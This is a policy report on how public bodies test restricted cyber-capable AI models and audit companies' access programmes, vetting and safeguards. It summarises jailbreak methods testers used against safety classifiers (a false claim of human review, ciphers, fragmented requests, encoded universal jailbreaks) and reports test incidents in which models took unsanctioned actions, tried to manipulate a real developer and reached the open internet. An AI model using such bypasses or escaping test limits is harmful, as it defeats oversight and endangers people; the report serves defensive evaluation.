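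Testing agreements have given public evaluators more access to models. Anthropic says it gave CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) versions of its models ranging from fully protected to unprotected, along with the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on what the filters should block. It says the evaluators could also see the filters' scores for their attempts, which helped them refine their attacks.

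An evaluator can lose this access when a developer releases its next model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations did get it. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and Anthropic did not explain why. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that only approved partners could use the model, which has relaxed safeguards. Private companies were therefore using a model that AISI had not tested before its release.

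Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The British government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and one refusal doesn't show that American companies in general have stopped cooperating. Later in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

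The AI Office has had the legal power to demand access to models since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists its main powers under the AI Act, which cover documents (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92) and corrective measures (Article 93). Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to test it. It may do so to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when a company's documents are not enough to establish it. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and a company that refuses risks a fine.

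Access under Article 92 is harder to lose because the company can't simply withdraw it. The company can still argue that the Act doesn't cover the model or challenge the demand in court. The US government can also interfere. During the export restrictions in June, a European demand would have left Anthropic with opposite orders from two governments.

| | Joining as a user | Testing by agreement | Demanding access under the AI Act |
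|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The company, in some cases after US government review | The company | The Commission requires the company to give it |
| What the body can see | Outputs, in the configuration supplied | Outputs with safeguards on or off, and any internal documents the company shares | The model, its source code and the documents needed for the inquiry |
| What it may publish | Whatever its contract allows | Whatever the agreement allows; AISI and CAISI have published scores | Its findings, but not trade secrets |
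| Who can end access | The company or the US government | The company or the US government | The EU's courts; US export controls could also block it |

A public body can test an open-weight model without permission because anyone can download the model's files. CAISI, the American evaluator, downloaded a Chinese company's model from a public website and ran it on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones.

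### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the fullest public test of a restricted model. The institute began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

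Each exercise tests a particular skill, whereas a real intrusion requires dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

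Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would get into well-defended ones. The model failed to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

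Ten attempts are also very few. If the model's true success rate were anywhere from about 7% to 65%, three successes in ten would not be surprising. And even a rate of 30% is high for an attacker who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the list prices Anthropic announced for Mythos Preview, depending on the mix of input and output. A criminal with a stolen member account could afford that, or could leave the member to pay. But on a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the staff, who could then shut the attacker out. AISI's result is therefore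 worrying for a small organisation with nobody watching its network, but it is much weaker evidence of the risk to a large bank.

The score was soon out of date. By May, AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both simulated networks. The research group Epoch AI found that some of the disagreement about the model's abilities came from people describing an earlier version. A regulator that relies on a published test needs to know which version the evaluator tested, since the company may change the model without changing its name.

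### ExploitBench and the choice of test

CAISI published its Mythos Preview scores in an appendix to its July report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 possible achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage achieved across all the flaws. CAISI also ran capture-the-flag exercises.

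| Model | ExploitBench (%) | Capture-the-flag exercises (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, but the gap between them on the exercises was within the margin of error. AISI got a similar result for the exercises. In a later round reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level exercises and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Epoch AI attributes part of the early confusion about the two models to tests on which both scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview also did better on an academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, cited by Mosk, where it produced working exploits for 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120.

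This matters for a regulator because GPT-5.5 was publicly available, with limits on high-risk requests, while access to Mythos Preview was restricted. If a regulator had judged by the exercises alone, either the restriction would have seemed pointless or GPT-5.5 would have seemed under-protected. ExploitBench gives a better reason for treating the two models differently.

In ExploitBench, CAISI gives the model a flaw and its patch, so the test doesn't measure how well a model finds unknown flaws. This more closely resembles the work of an attacker who studies a newly published patch and then targets people who haven't installed it. The test also covers only one piece of software. CAISI switched off the separate filters that companies place around their models, but left in place the refusals trained into the models. If a model refused some tasks, its score would understate what it could do.

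Anthropic found earlier public benchmarks too easy for Mythos Preview, so it worked with the researchers behind ExploitBench on tests of its models. CAISI wrote and ran its own version of the test, which gives outsiders a result that doesn't depend on the company's calculations. However, CAISI still reached the American models through cloud services and had to rely on the supplier to provide the version it asked for.

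### Tests of later models

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and compared it with the leading American models. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July and updated in August, shows how quickly Mythos Preview's April result stopped being unusual. By the time of the assessment, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, compared with 22 for the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April. These averages are better evidence of progress than the number of completed attacks, because a difference between 3 and 7 successes in ten could easily be chance.

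The evaluators tested the American models with the companies' filters off, and the public versions have them on, so these figures don't show that any paying customer could carry out the attack. Even so, the figures mean that a company with an ordinary commercial model now has to make much the same decision about trusted users as Anthropic made for Mythos Preview. A public body that examines only models sold under a restricted name would miss some systems that can do the same things.

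Open-weight models remain behind the leading models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. It never managed to run code of its choosing in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. But its average of 17 steps was slightly higher than the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow security tasks. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks even with its safeguards in place. This gap of several months limits how long an access programme can keep an ability away from attackers, however carefully the company vets its members.

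### How testing changed Anthropic's safeguards

CAISI and AISI found that a user could get past an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic fixed this. The testers also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking fragments, and Anthropic improved its detection of both.

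The testers developed a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for many different requests, by encoding whole exchanges in a form that the filters did not recognise. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack rather than blocking only that encoding. The testers later built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one by repeatedly improving it, and Anthropic was using the result to strengthen its defences.

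This is Anthropic's own account, and it gives no figures for how much harder the safeguards became to defeat. But the examples are specific, and the company admits to weaknesses it could have kept quiet about. The deep access seems to have helped a lot. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one defence after another, and in critical phases they spoke to Anthropic's engineers every day. An investigator using a legal demand might get the same files but less help in understanding them.

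Better filters mainly protect against people outside an access programme. For members, the company relies on other controls, such as identity checks and monitoring, which the work on the classifiers did not test.

### Staff, contractors and a safe place to test

The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. If the staff were split equally among those four risks, nine people would work on cyber offence across all the developers that the Act covers. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and no enforcement work. The AI Office's unit can probably examine a few models closely each year, but it could not keep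 up with every new version.

Contractors can add to the Commission's capacity to test models. In 2025 the Commission invited bids from outside firms to help assess the risks of general-purpose models, including cyber offence. Contractors can bring skills that the Commission can't recruit at public-sector pay. They may also work, or hope to work, for the developers whose models they are testing, so the Commission would need to know about their other clients before giving them a restricted model. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre could also help, since both already test models.

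A public body must also be able to test a dangerous model without causing harm. In most cases the model stays on the company's or a cloud provider's computers, so an evaluator is unlikely to lose the model's files, but it can lose control of an account or leak working exploits that the model has written. The model may also act outside the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models on two simulated networks between 25 and 28 July. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those attempts. Mythos 5, tested without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer.

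If this can happen at one of the most experienced public evaluators, a newer team should expect it too. In September, Anthropic published a review of four similar incidents, in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. The test network needs to have no internet access, or at least tightly limited access, and someone has to watch the model's actions and be able to stop it at once. The AI Office could avoid building its own secure laboratory by testing on a company's premises, but the company might then see which tests the Office was running and prepare for them next time.

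### Hungary's proposal for safety teams inside laboratories

Hungary wants the EU to place its own experts inside the laboratories. In an informal discussion paper in October, it proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST, whose members would join a company during a model's development and testing. They would assess the risks and could slow or stop the development of a model they considered too dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, defended the idea on 1 December before a meeting of EU telecoms ministers (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). He noted that Amodei had also called for independent outside experts in development and testing, but said that voluntary promises by companies were not enough.

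The proposal's main attraction is timing. A team already on site would know about a model before the first partner received it, when the AI Act is least certain to apply. It could also ask engineers about a worrying result the same day instead of waiting for a written reply.

Developers have been asking for something much milder than an official with the power to stop a project. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported in September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favoured fast-changing industry practices developed alongside government oversight. They made that argument before Hungary published its paper, so they were not responding to it.

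There are also practical objections. Article 92 doesn't provide for officials to work permanently in companies' offices, many of which are in the United States. A power to halt development would probably require new legislation, and an American company could respond by keeping Europeans out of its most advanced projects. Staffing would also be a problem, since placing two experts at each of five developers would take ten people, more than a quarter of the AI Office's current evaluation unit.

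Officials find it harder to stay independent when they work beside the same engineers every day and depend on them for explanations. The EU could rotate the team's members, although each newcomer would need months to learn how the company works. If a team raised no objection to a model that later caused harm, the company could say that the EU had approved it. A team that could observe, question and report, but not stop the work, would avoid some of these problems and be much easier to set up. But it would leave the final decision with the company, which is what Tanács objects to.

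### What access to a model leaves out

The main error for a regulator to avoid is assuming that access to the model is enough to assess the programme. Suppose two companies offer identical models to security teams. One confirms each applicant's identity, limits what they may attack and suspends accounts with unusual activity. The other admits anyone with a business email address and does not monitor them afterwards. ENISA could run every available test on both models and get the same scores, although the second programme would be far more dangerous.

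Even the tests involve choices that a user can't see. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's tests of what GPT-6 Astra could do. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could do the task but was unwilling to. This is cautious because it avoids mistaking reluctance for inability. Someone who only ran the model would see the refusal, but not how OpenAI had scored it or why.

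Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which such judgements arise, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Each company would then have to explain its decision at each point, so the Office could compare companies and ask why one differed from the rest. For an access programme, the list could include deciding how much evidence of identity is enough and how suspicious an account must look before the company suspends it. But explaining a rule does not show that the company follows it. To check that, a regulator needs records that access to the model does not provide: the applications the company accepted and refused, its notes on the difficult ones and its log of suspended accounts.

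## Checking how companies choose who gets access

An examiner who obtained a company's vetting records would need a standard to judge them by. The company's own published entry rules are a good starting point, because it would have little ground to object to being held to them. Anthropic publishes much more detail than OpenAI, but both leave out most of what an outsider would need to tell whether they apply their rules evenly.

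### From application to removal

Applicants to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program start at an online portal. An administrator submits one application for the organisation, with its legal name, address, registration number and a description of its security work. The person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that an outside company, Persona Identities, runs Anthropic's identity checks. Someone who fails because of a blurred photo or an expired document can try again, and can contact Anthropic through an online form if they run out of attempts.

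Defense Access, the lowest tier, requires little more than this. For Red Team Access, which covers authorised break-in tests, Anthropic also wants evidence of skill and authority. A company's own testing team must prove that the company has a security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A firm that tests other companies' systems commercially can submit a single item, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Even suitable evidence doesn't guarantee approval. But a CVE credit is weaker evidence of a firm's expertise now that AI models find so many flaws, so an examiner might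 ask how many firms were approved on the basis of a CVE credit alone.

Applicants must also meet security requirements. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and weekly replacement of API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. The upper tiers add background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic asks organisations to "attest" to these controls, so it seems to rely on the applicant's word for some of them. It enforces others through software. For example, an organisation that exceeds its tier's user limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra people. An examiner's time is better spent on the attested controls, because software can't confirm that an employer ran a background check. The examiner would also have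 to ask which rule on API keys applies, because Anthropic tells Red Team applicants to replace them weekly but, on the same page, tells console administrators to switch them off.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access, the top tier. Applicants for that tier must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. An organisation that qualifies for a lower tier gets that tier while it waits.

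Anthropic monitors members after admission. It normally requires them to let it retain their data, and people review what its automated systems flag. However, some organisations have an exemption under which Anthropic keeps no data. The exemption also covers their internal use of the programme's models, but not products they offer to customers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), an academic proposal for matching access to a model's capability, says such controls are meant to ensure that someone identifiable is accountable for the use, that the use is recorded, and that somebody can intervene. For exempt members' internal work, Anthropic knows who is accountable but may have no record for an examiner to check. There may be good reasons for an exemption, such as a bank's duty of confidentiality, but a supervisor should know which members have one and what monitoring replaces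 the missing data.

A member can lose access for breaking Anthropic's policies or for serving outside customers without separate approval. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days.

OpenAI's process for individuals relies more on hardware. An applicant for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and register a physical security key, a device that proves the user's identity at login. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to comply, and OpenAI can withdraw approval from anyone who later removes the key. Organisations apply separately, and OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities and intended work. It then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about how a hospital compares with a security start-up on that last factor, so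 an examiner would need to see any internal guidance on it.

### How the two companies' tiers compare

| Tier | Evidence | Published security conditions | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Identity or business registration; description of work | Multi-factor authentication; stricter login and key rules from 15 December 2026 | Two days |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Identity check for individuals; organisations may have to describe their capabilities and planned work | Hardware key for individuals; separate onboarding for organisations | None given |
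| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Proof of skill, and of authority for in-house teams | Background checks, controlled devices, network limits | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations may have to describe their capabilities and planned work | Separate onboarding | None given |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems; reasons why Red Team Access is not enough | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection | None |
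| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Separate approval for organisations with Daybreak Red | Connections only from approved internet addresses | None given |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lowest tiers give access to different things, though they look similar. Anthropic offers its most capable models in every tier and varies how much the filters block. OpenAI loosens the safeguards for Daybreak Blue users only on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, and normally keeps the standard safeguards on its newest, GPT-6.2 Astra. If a dishonest applicant got into the lowest tier, the damage would therefore depend heavily on the remaining filters at Anthropic, and at OpenAI partly on which models had kept the standard safeguards.

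The companies also have different rules for security firms that work for clients. OpenAI bars members from using Daybreak Access for customers or outside users and directs them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic lets an approved firm's staff use the model on a client's systems if the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It has also begun to accept applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model. Anthropic's arrangements let small organisations benefit that would never apply themselves, but they make vetting harder to check. Anthropic approves the service, while the security firm deals with the clients, so an examiner would need both companies' records to find out whether each client owned the systems under test.

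### What the companies don't publish

Neither company's programme pages give the number of applicants, the share refused or a full list of members, or describe an independent appeal process. Applicants can reapply to Anthropic after a week, but the same company decides again. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it.

Companies have good reason not to explain individual refusals precisely, because the explanation would help an impostor apply more convincingly next time. Publishing a member list could also show attackers which organisations have powerful tools. But neither concern applies to yearly totals by tier and country, and a regulator could read the member list in confidence.

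Anthropic's published reasons for refusal became less informative during the autumn. In October, Anthropic listed factors that might count against an organisation, including a main business outside defence, an identity it could not confirm, and a legal environment in which someone might compel access. It also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By early December, the list was no longer on the programme page. Anthropic may still apply the same criteria, but applicants can't tell from the page whether it does.

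### The power to choose winners

When a company controls a scarce security tool, its vetting decisions affect competition as well as safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure and now also compete on access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before the June expansion. Anthropic said then that it would next prioritise essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. These priorities are sensible, but they leave Anthropic to decide which of two competing providers is essential.

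Anthropic also sells security products, including code scans that run on Mythos 5, and by August it was working with partners to put the model into their tools. In October the Cyber Verification Program was still not reviewing applications from firms that wanted to build products on Anthropic's models. Safety could explain this, since a product can spread a model's abilities to thousands of unvetted people. But a firm with a rival scanner would have had to wait while Anthropic sold its own, and outsiders can't tell whether safety was the only reason. Separating the staff who vet applicants from those who sell scans would help, and an examiner could check that they are separate by reading the messages between them.

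The government has also had a say in who gets access. In the spring, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to the roughly 50 that had Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. About a month later, Anthropic let in some 150 organisations. Nobody has published why officials changed their minds, or whether the list changed first.

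### Four ways to divide the work

A company can decide alone who gets access, as both companies appear to do for most applicants. In April, Anthropic explained its restriction by saying, "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Deciding alone is fast and draws on the company's inside knowledge, but applicants and anyone a badly chosen member might harm have to trust the company.

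Alternatively, the company decides who gets access and a supervisor examines how it decides, as in banking. Laws against money laundering require a bank to establish who a customer is, who ultimately owns a corporate customer and what the account is for. The bank must then watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. It still chooses its own customers, and the supervisor doesn't normally approve each account. Instead, the supervisor reads the bank's procedures and checks a sample of customer files to see whether staff followed them. If they didn't, it can fine the bank or order it to improve.

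Under this approach, Anthropic or OpenAI would still choose the members of an access programme, but a public body would read the reviewers' instructions, check a sample of decisions and order the company to fix the process if it was faulty.

Vetting security testers differs from vetting bank customers in several ways. No law specifies what makes a security tester trustworthy, whereas banks follow detailed legal standards for identifying customers. A bank can sometimes freeze or recover stolen money, but nobody can take back a working exploit after a user has copied it, so checks before admission matter more and later monitoring can repair less. A rejected security firm may find only one or two other companies with a comparable model, while a rejected bank customer can usually try another bank. When the penalty for accepting a bad customer greatly exceeds what they lose by refusing a good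 one, some banks drop whole groups, such as charities that work in war zones. An AI company under similar pressure might turn away small firms and foreign applicants. A supervisor would therefore have to examine refusals as closely as admissions, which bank examiners have less reason to do.

A company and a government can also choose together who gets access, as Anthropic and the US government do for Specialized Access, and as companies and the government would for trusted partners under section 3 of Executive Order 14409. A government may know things no company could find out, for instance that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service. But neither the company nor the government has to answer for the result. A rejected power company can't tell whether Anthropic doubted its security or an official disliked its country. Anthropic and the government could largely fix this by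 recording separately what each recommended and why, and by settling in advance who decides when they disagree.

Under the fourth arrangement, the state licenses users. American law treats controlled medicines this way. A pharmacy must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration before handling them, and a manufacturer may supply only registered customers. A licence for advanced security models could spare a tester from proving its identity to every AI company, and a statute could give rejected applicants a right of appeal. But an agency would have to process thousands of applications while the models changed every few months. A licence also can't show whether the holder has kept its account secure since receiving the licence.

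The United States came close to this fourth arrangement in the summer of 2026, but without the statute. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only after the Commerce Department gave permission. The German broadcaster DW noted that more than 100 companies and institutions would get Mythos 5, but the administration had not revealed how it would vet them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." His company would rather choose its own customers, but applicants also had reason to object, since they had no published criteria to meet.

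The banking arrangement looks best for most members because it leaves thousands of routine decisions with the company and still lets someone outside discover a bad selection process. Joint selection is easier to justify in the top tier, where there are fewer applicants, the possible harm is greater and a government may hold secret information about some applicants.

### When a regulator has to apply

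OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defenders in April. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* cites a single unnamed source as saying that government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether its separate form for governments applies different criteria. Anthropic asks a government testing team for much the same evidence as a corporate one, except for proof of a security programme.

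It makes sense to treat an agency that wants to scan its own code like any other applicant, because criminals impersonate public bodies and real agencies lose control of accounts. A conflict of interest arises when the agency may later have to investigate Anthropic. Anthropic can reject the agency's application, and if it retains the agency's data, it may be able to work out what the agency is testing.

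The programmes' terms may not suit a regulator's work either. Anthropic's basic approval covers security work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure, and OpenAI limits members to systems that they own or have permission to test. If a regulator tried to find out whether the company's safeguards fail, the company could object that this falls outside the approved use. Anthropic's October criteria add a further difficulty, because a company that worries about compelled access might see an applicant's legal powers as a reason for caution. Anthropic has not said that it treats regulators in this way.

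*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would give auditors and authorised attackers a separate class of access across its two upper tiers, so they wouldn't have to compete with customers for a place. A company could still check an inspector's identity and the security of the inspector's computers, but it could refuse access only on those grounds and would have to do so in writing. In the EU, ENISA uses the models and the AI Office enforces the law, but this split helps only in part. The AI Office need not lose its own access in a dispute over enforcement, but ENISA still could.

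### How vetting fails and what would show it

| Failure | Record to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Identity-check results, registry entries and links to evidence | Names that don't match; supposedly separate applicants with the same payment details |
| Careless contractor | Lists of the contractor's account holders, and login logs | Active accounts for people who have left; logins by people whom nobody approved |
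| Favouritism | Reviewers' notes on accepted and refused applications, with dates; messages from sales staff | Similar evidence but different outcomes; large customers moved ahead in the queue |
| Wrongful refusal | Refused applications, the reasons given and any later decision | A reason that appears in no rule; approval on a second attempt with no new evidence |

Even when vetting works perfectly, it can fail to control who uses a model, because outsiders can reach it without applying. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's account that a handful of people in a private online forum had used Mythos Preview since its launch day, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic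 had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor, and that a contractor's employee appeared to have been involved. Anthropic's statement doesn't confirm every detail of Bloomberg's account or establish whether the contractor was careless. If the account is right, the group had used the model for two weeks before the public heard about it. An examiner would want to know when Anthropic first noticed, and would have to extend the inspection to suppliers that never applied to join the programme.

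Identity checks can go wrong. OpenAI has apologised for a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users and invited them to apply again. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts the error affected, or whether it let in people who should have failed the checks. If it did, a supervisor should ask what those people did with the model, but if the error only caused honest users to lose access, the remedy is to restore it quickly.

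### Drawing a sample of member files

An examiner rarely has time to read every file but can draw some at random. Suppose 10 of a programme's 200 member files are defective, meaning that a required identity check or piece of evidence is missing. The examiner wants a 95% chance of finding at least one. The easiest way to work out how many files to draw is to calculate the chance of missing all ten.

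On the first draw, 190 of the 200 files are sound. If the examiner draws a sound one, 189 of the remaining 199 are sound, and so on. For 51 draws, the calculation is

chance of missing all ten = (190/200) × (189/199) × … × (140/150) ≈ 0.049

The chance of finding at least one defective file is therefore 1 − 0.049, or about 95.1%. With 50 files it would be 94.8%, so 51 is the smallest sample that meets the target. The sample would contain two or three defective files on average.

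The chance of finding a defective file depends on how many there are, which the examiner doesn't know beforehand. If there were only two, the same sample of 51 would include at least one about 45% of the time. If there were just one, the chance would be about 26%, and the examiner would have to read 190 of the 200 files to reach 95%. A clean sample of 51 is good evidence against widespread carelessness but weak evidence against a single dangerous member. An examiner should therefore read every file in the top tier and sample only the lower ones.

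The calculation also assumes that the examiner recognises every defect they see. If the examiner overlooks one defective file in five, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to about 90%. Good forgeries are harder to detect because the file looks complete even on a careful reading. To catch one, the examiner has to contact the registry or the certifying body directly.

The company mustn't choose the sample, and the examiner shouldn't rely on the company's member list, because a sample drawn from it would miss any member left off. Comparing the list with the accounts that have access would reveal these omissions and show whether former members still had working accounts.

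The examiner can't find wrongful refusals by sampling only members' files, because rejected applicants have no member file. The examiner needs a second sample, drawn from refused applications, and should pair each one with an accepted application that offered similar evidence. If the accepted organisations are mostly large customers or mostly American, the company should have to explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, such as better security at the larger firms, but it should appear in notes the reviewers wrote when they made the decision.

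## Auditing the company's security and safety claims

An audit would test the company's claims that it can protect the model from theft, that its filters work, and that someone would notice if an approved member started attacking third parties. Membership files can't be used to check these claims, because they only record whom the company let into its access programme. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing AI developers. The nearest thing to a working example is a series of reviews at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Those reviews deal with other risks, so they don't amount to an audit of Glasswing or its successor.

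### Claims that an auditor can test

An auditor can test a claim only if it is precise enough to be proved false. For example, an auditor could test the claim that "our filters stop at least 95% of requests for an exploit from users outside the programme", but not the claim that "our safeguards are strong". Four claims matter most for an access programme.

| Claim | Records to read | Possible test |
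|---|---|---|
| Thieves can't copy the model | Lists of people and machines that can reach the weights; past security incidents | Hired testers try to copy a dummy file stored in the same way |
| The filters stop dangerous requests in each tier | Filter settings for each tier; attacks that have worked before | Attack the version that members use |
| The company notices misuse by members | Alerts, and what reviewers did about them | Stage misuse from test accounts |
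| The public account of risk is accurate | Private risk assessments, drafts and staff objections | Compare the public wording with the private evidence |

The other safeguards depend on protecting the model's weights from theft, because anyone who copies the weights gets the model without the filters, vetting or monitoring. Brundage and colleagues say at least two frontier developers have already had research-related intellectual property stolen. They also warn that a company can defend its public service well while leaving the computers that train and store its models exposed. An auditor who tested only the members' login page would miss this weakness.

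### How an audit would run

The auditor and the company first agree on which claims to audit, which standard to apply and which exact versions of the model to cover. The standard can come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. Company policies are the easiest to apply, but using them gives companies a reason to keep their policies vague, because a company that promises little can pass more easily. Two companies can also both pass while doing very different things, because each is judged against its own promises.

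Companies would be easier to compare under Martino Lena's proposed public taxonomy, which lists the safety decisions that each developer would have to explain to the AI Office. OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, which raises the score, whereas any refusal in CAISI's exploit-writing test would have lowered the score. Both choices are defensible, but someone who saw only the scores wouldn't know that refusals were counted differently. If the taxonomy had an entry for refusals, an auditor could check each developer's stated choice against the test logs.

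A taxonomy doesn't set minimum requirements, but the AI Office could see from companies' first answers which choices were common and which were unusual, and later turn the better ones into a standard. The main danger is that companies get better at writing explanations without getting safer, so an auditor would still have to test a sample of the answers.

Next, the auditor should choose which records to read, and interview the staff who do the work as well as their managers. A reviewer on a night shift, for example, knows better than a manager how often the queue is too long to follow the rule for suspending a member. If records are too sensitive to leave the building, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read them on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise them. An AI summary would need its own check, since the auditor would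 be relying on the AI that wrote it.

Then come the tests, and their number matters. Suppose the auditor stages misuse from test accounts to see whether the company notices. If the monitoring misses a fraction m of such sessions, then

chance that it catches all n sessions = (1 − m)^n

If the company's monitoring misses 5% of sessions like those the auditor stages, the chance that it catches all 59 is just under 5%. So if it does catch all 59, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such sessions. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor would have to stage 299 sessions, and the company would have to catch them all.

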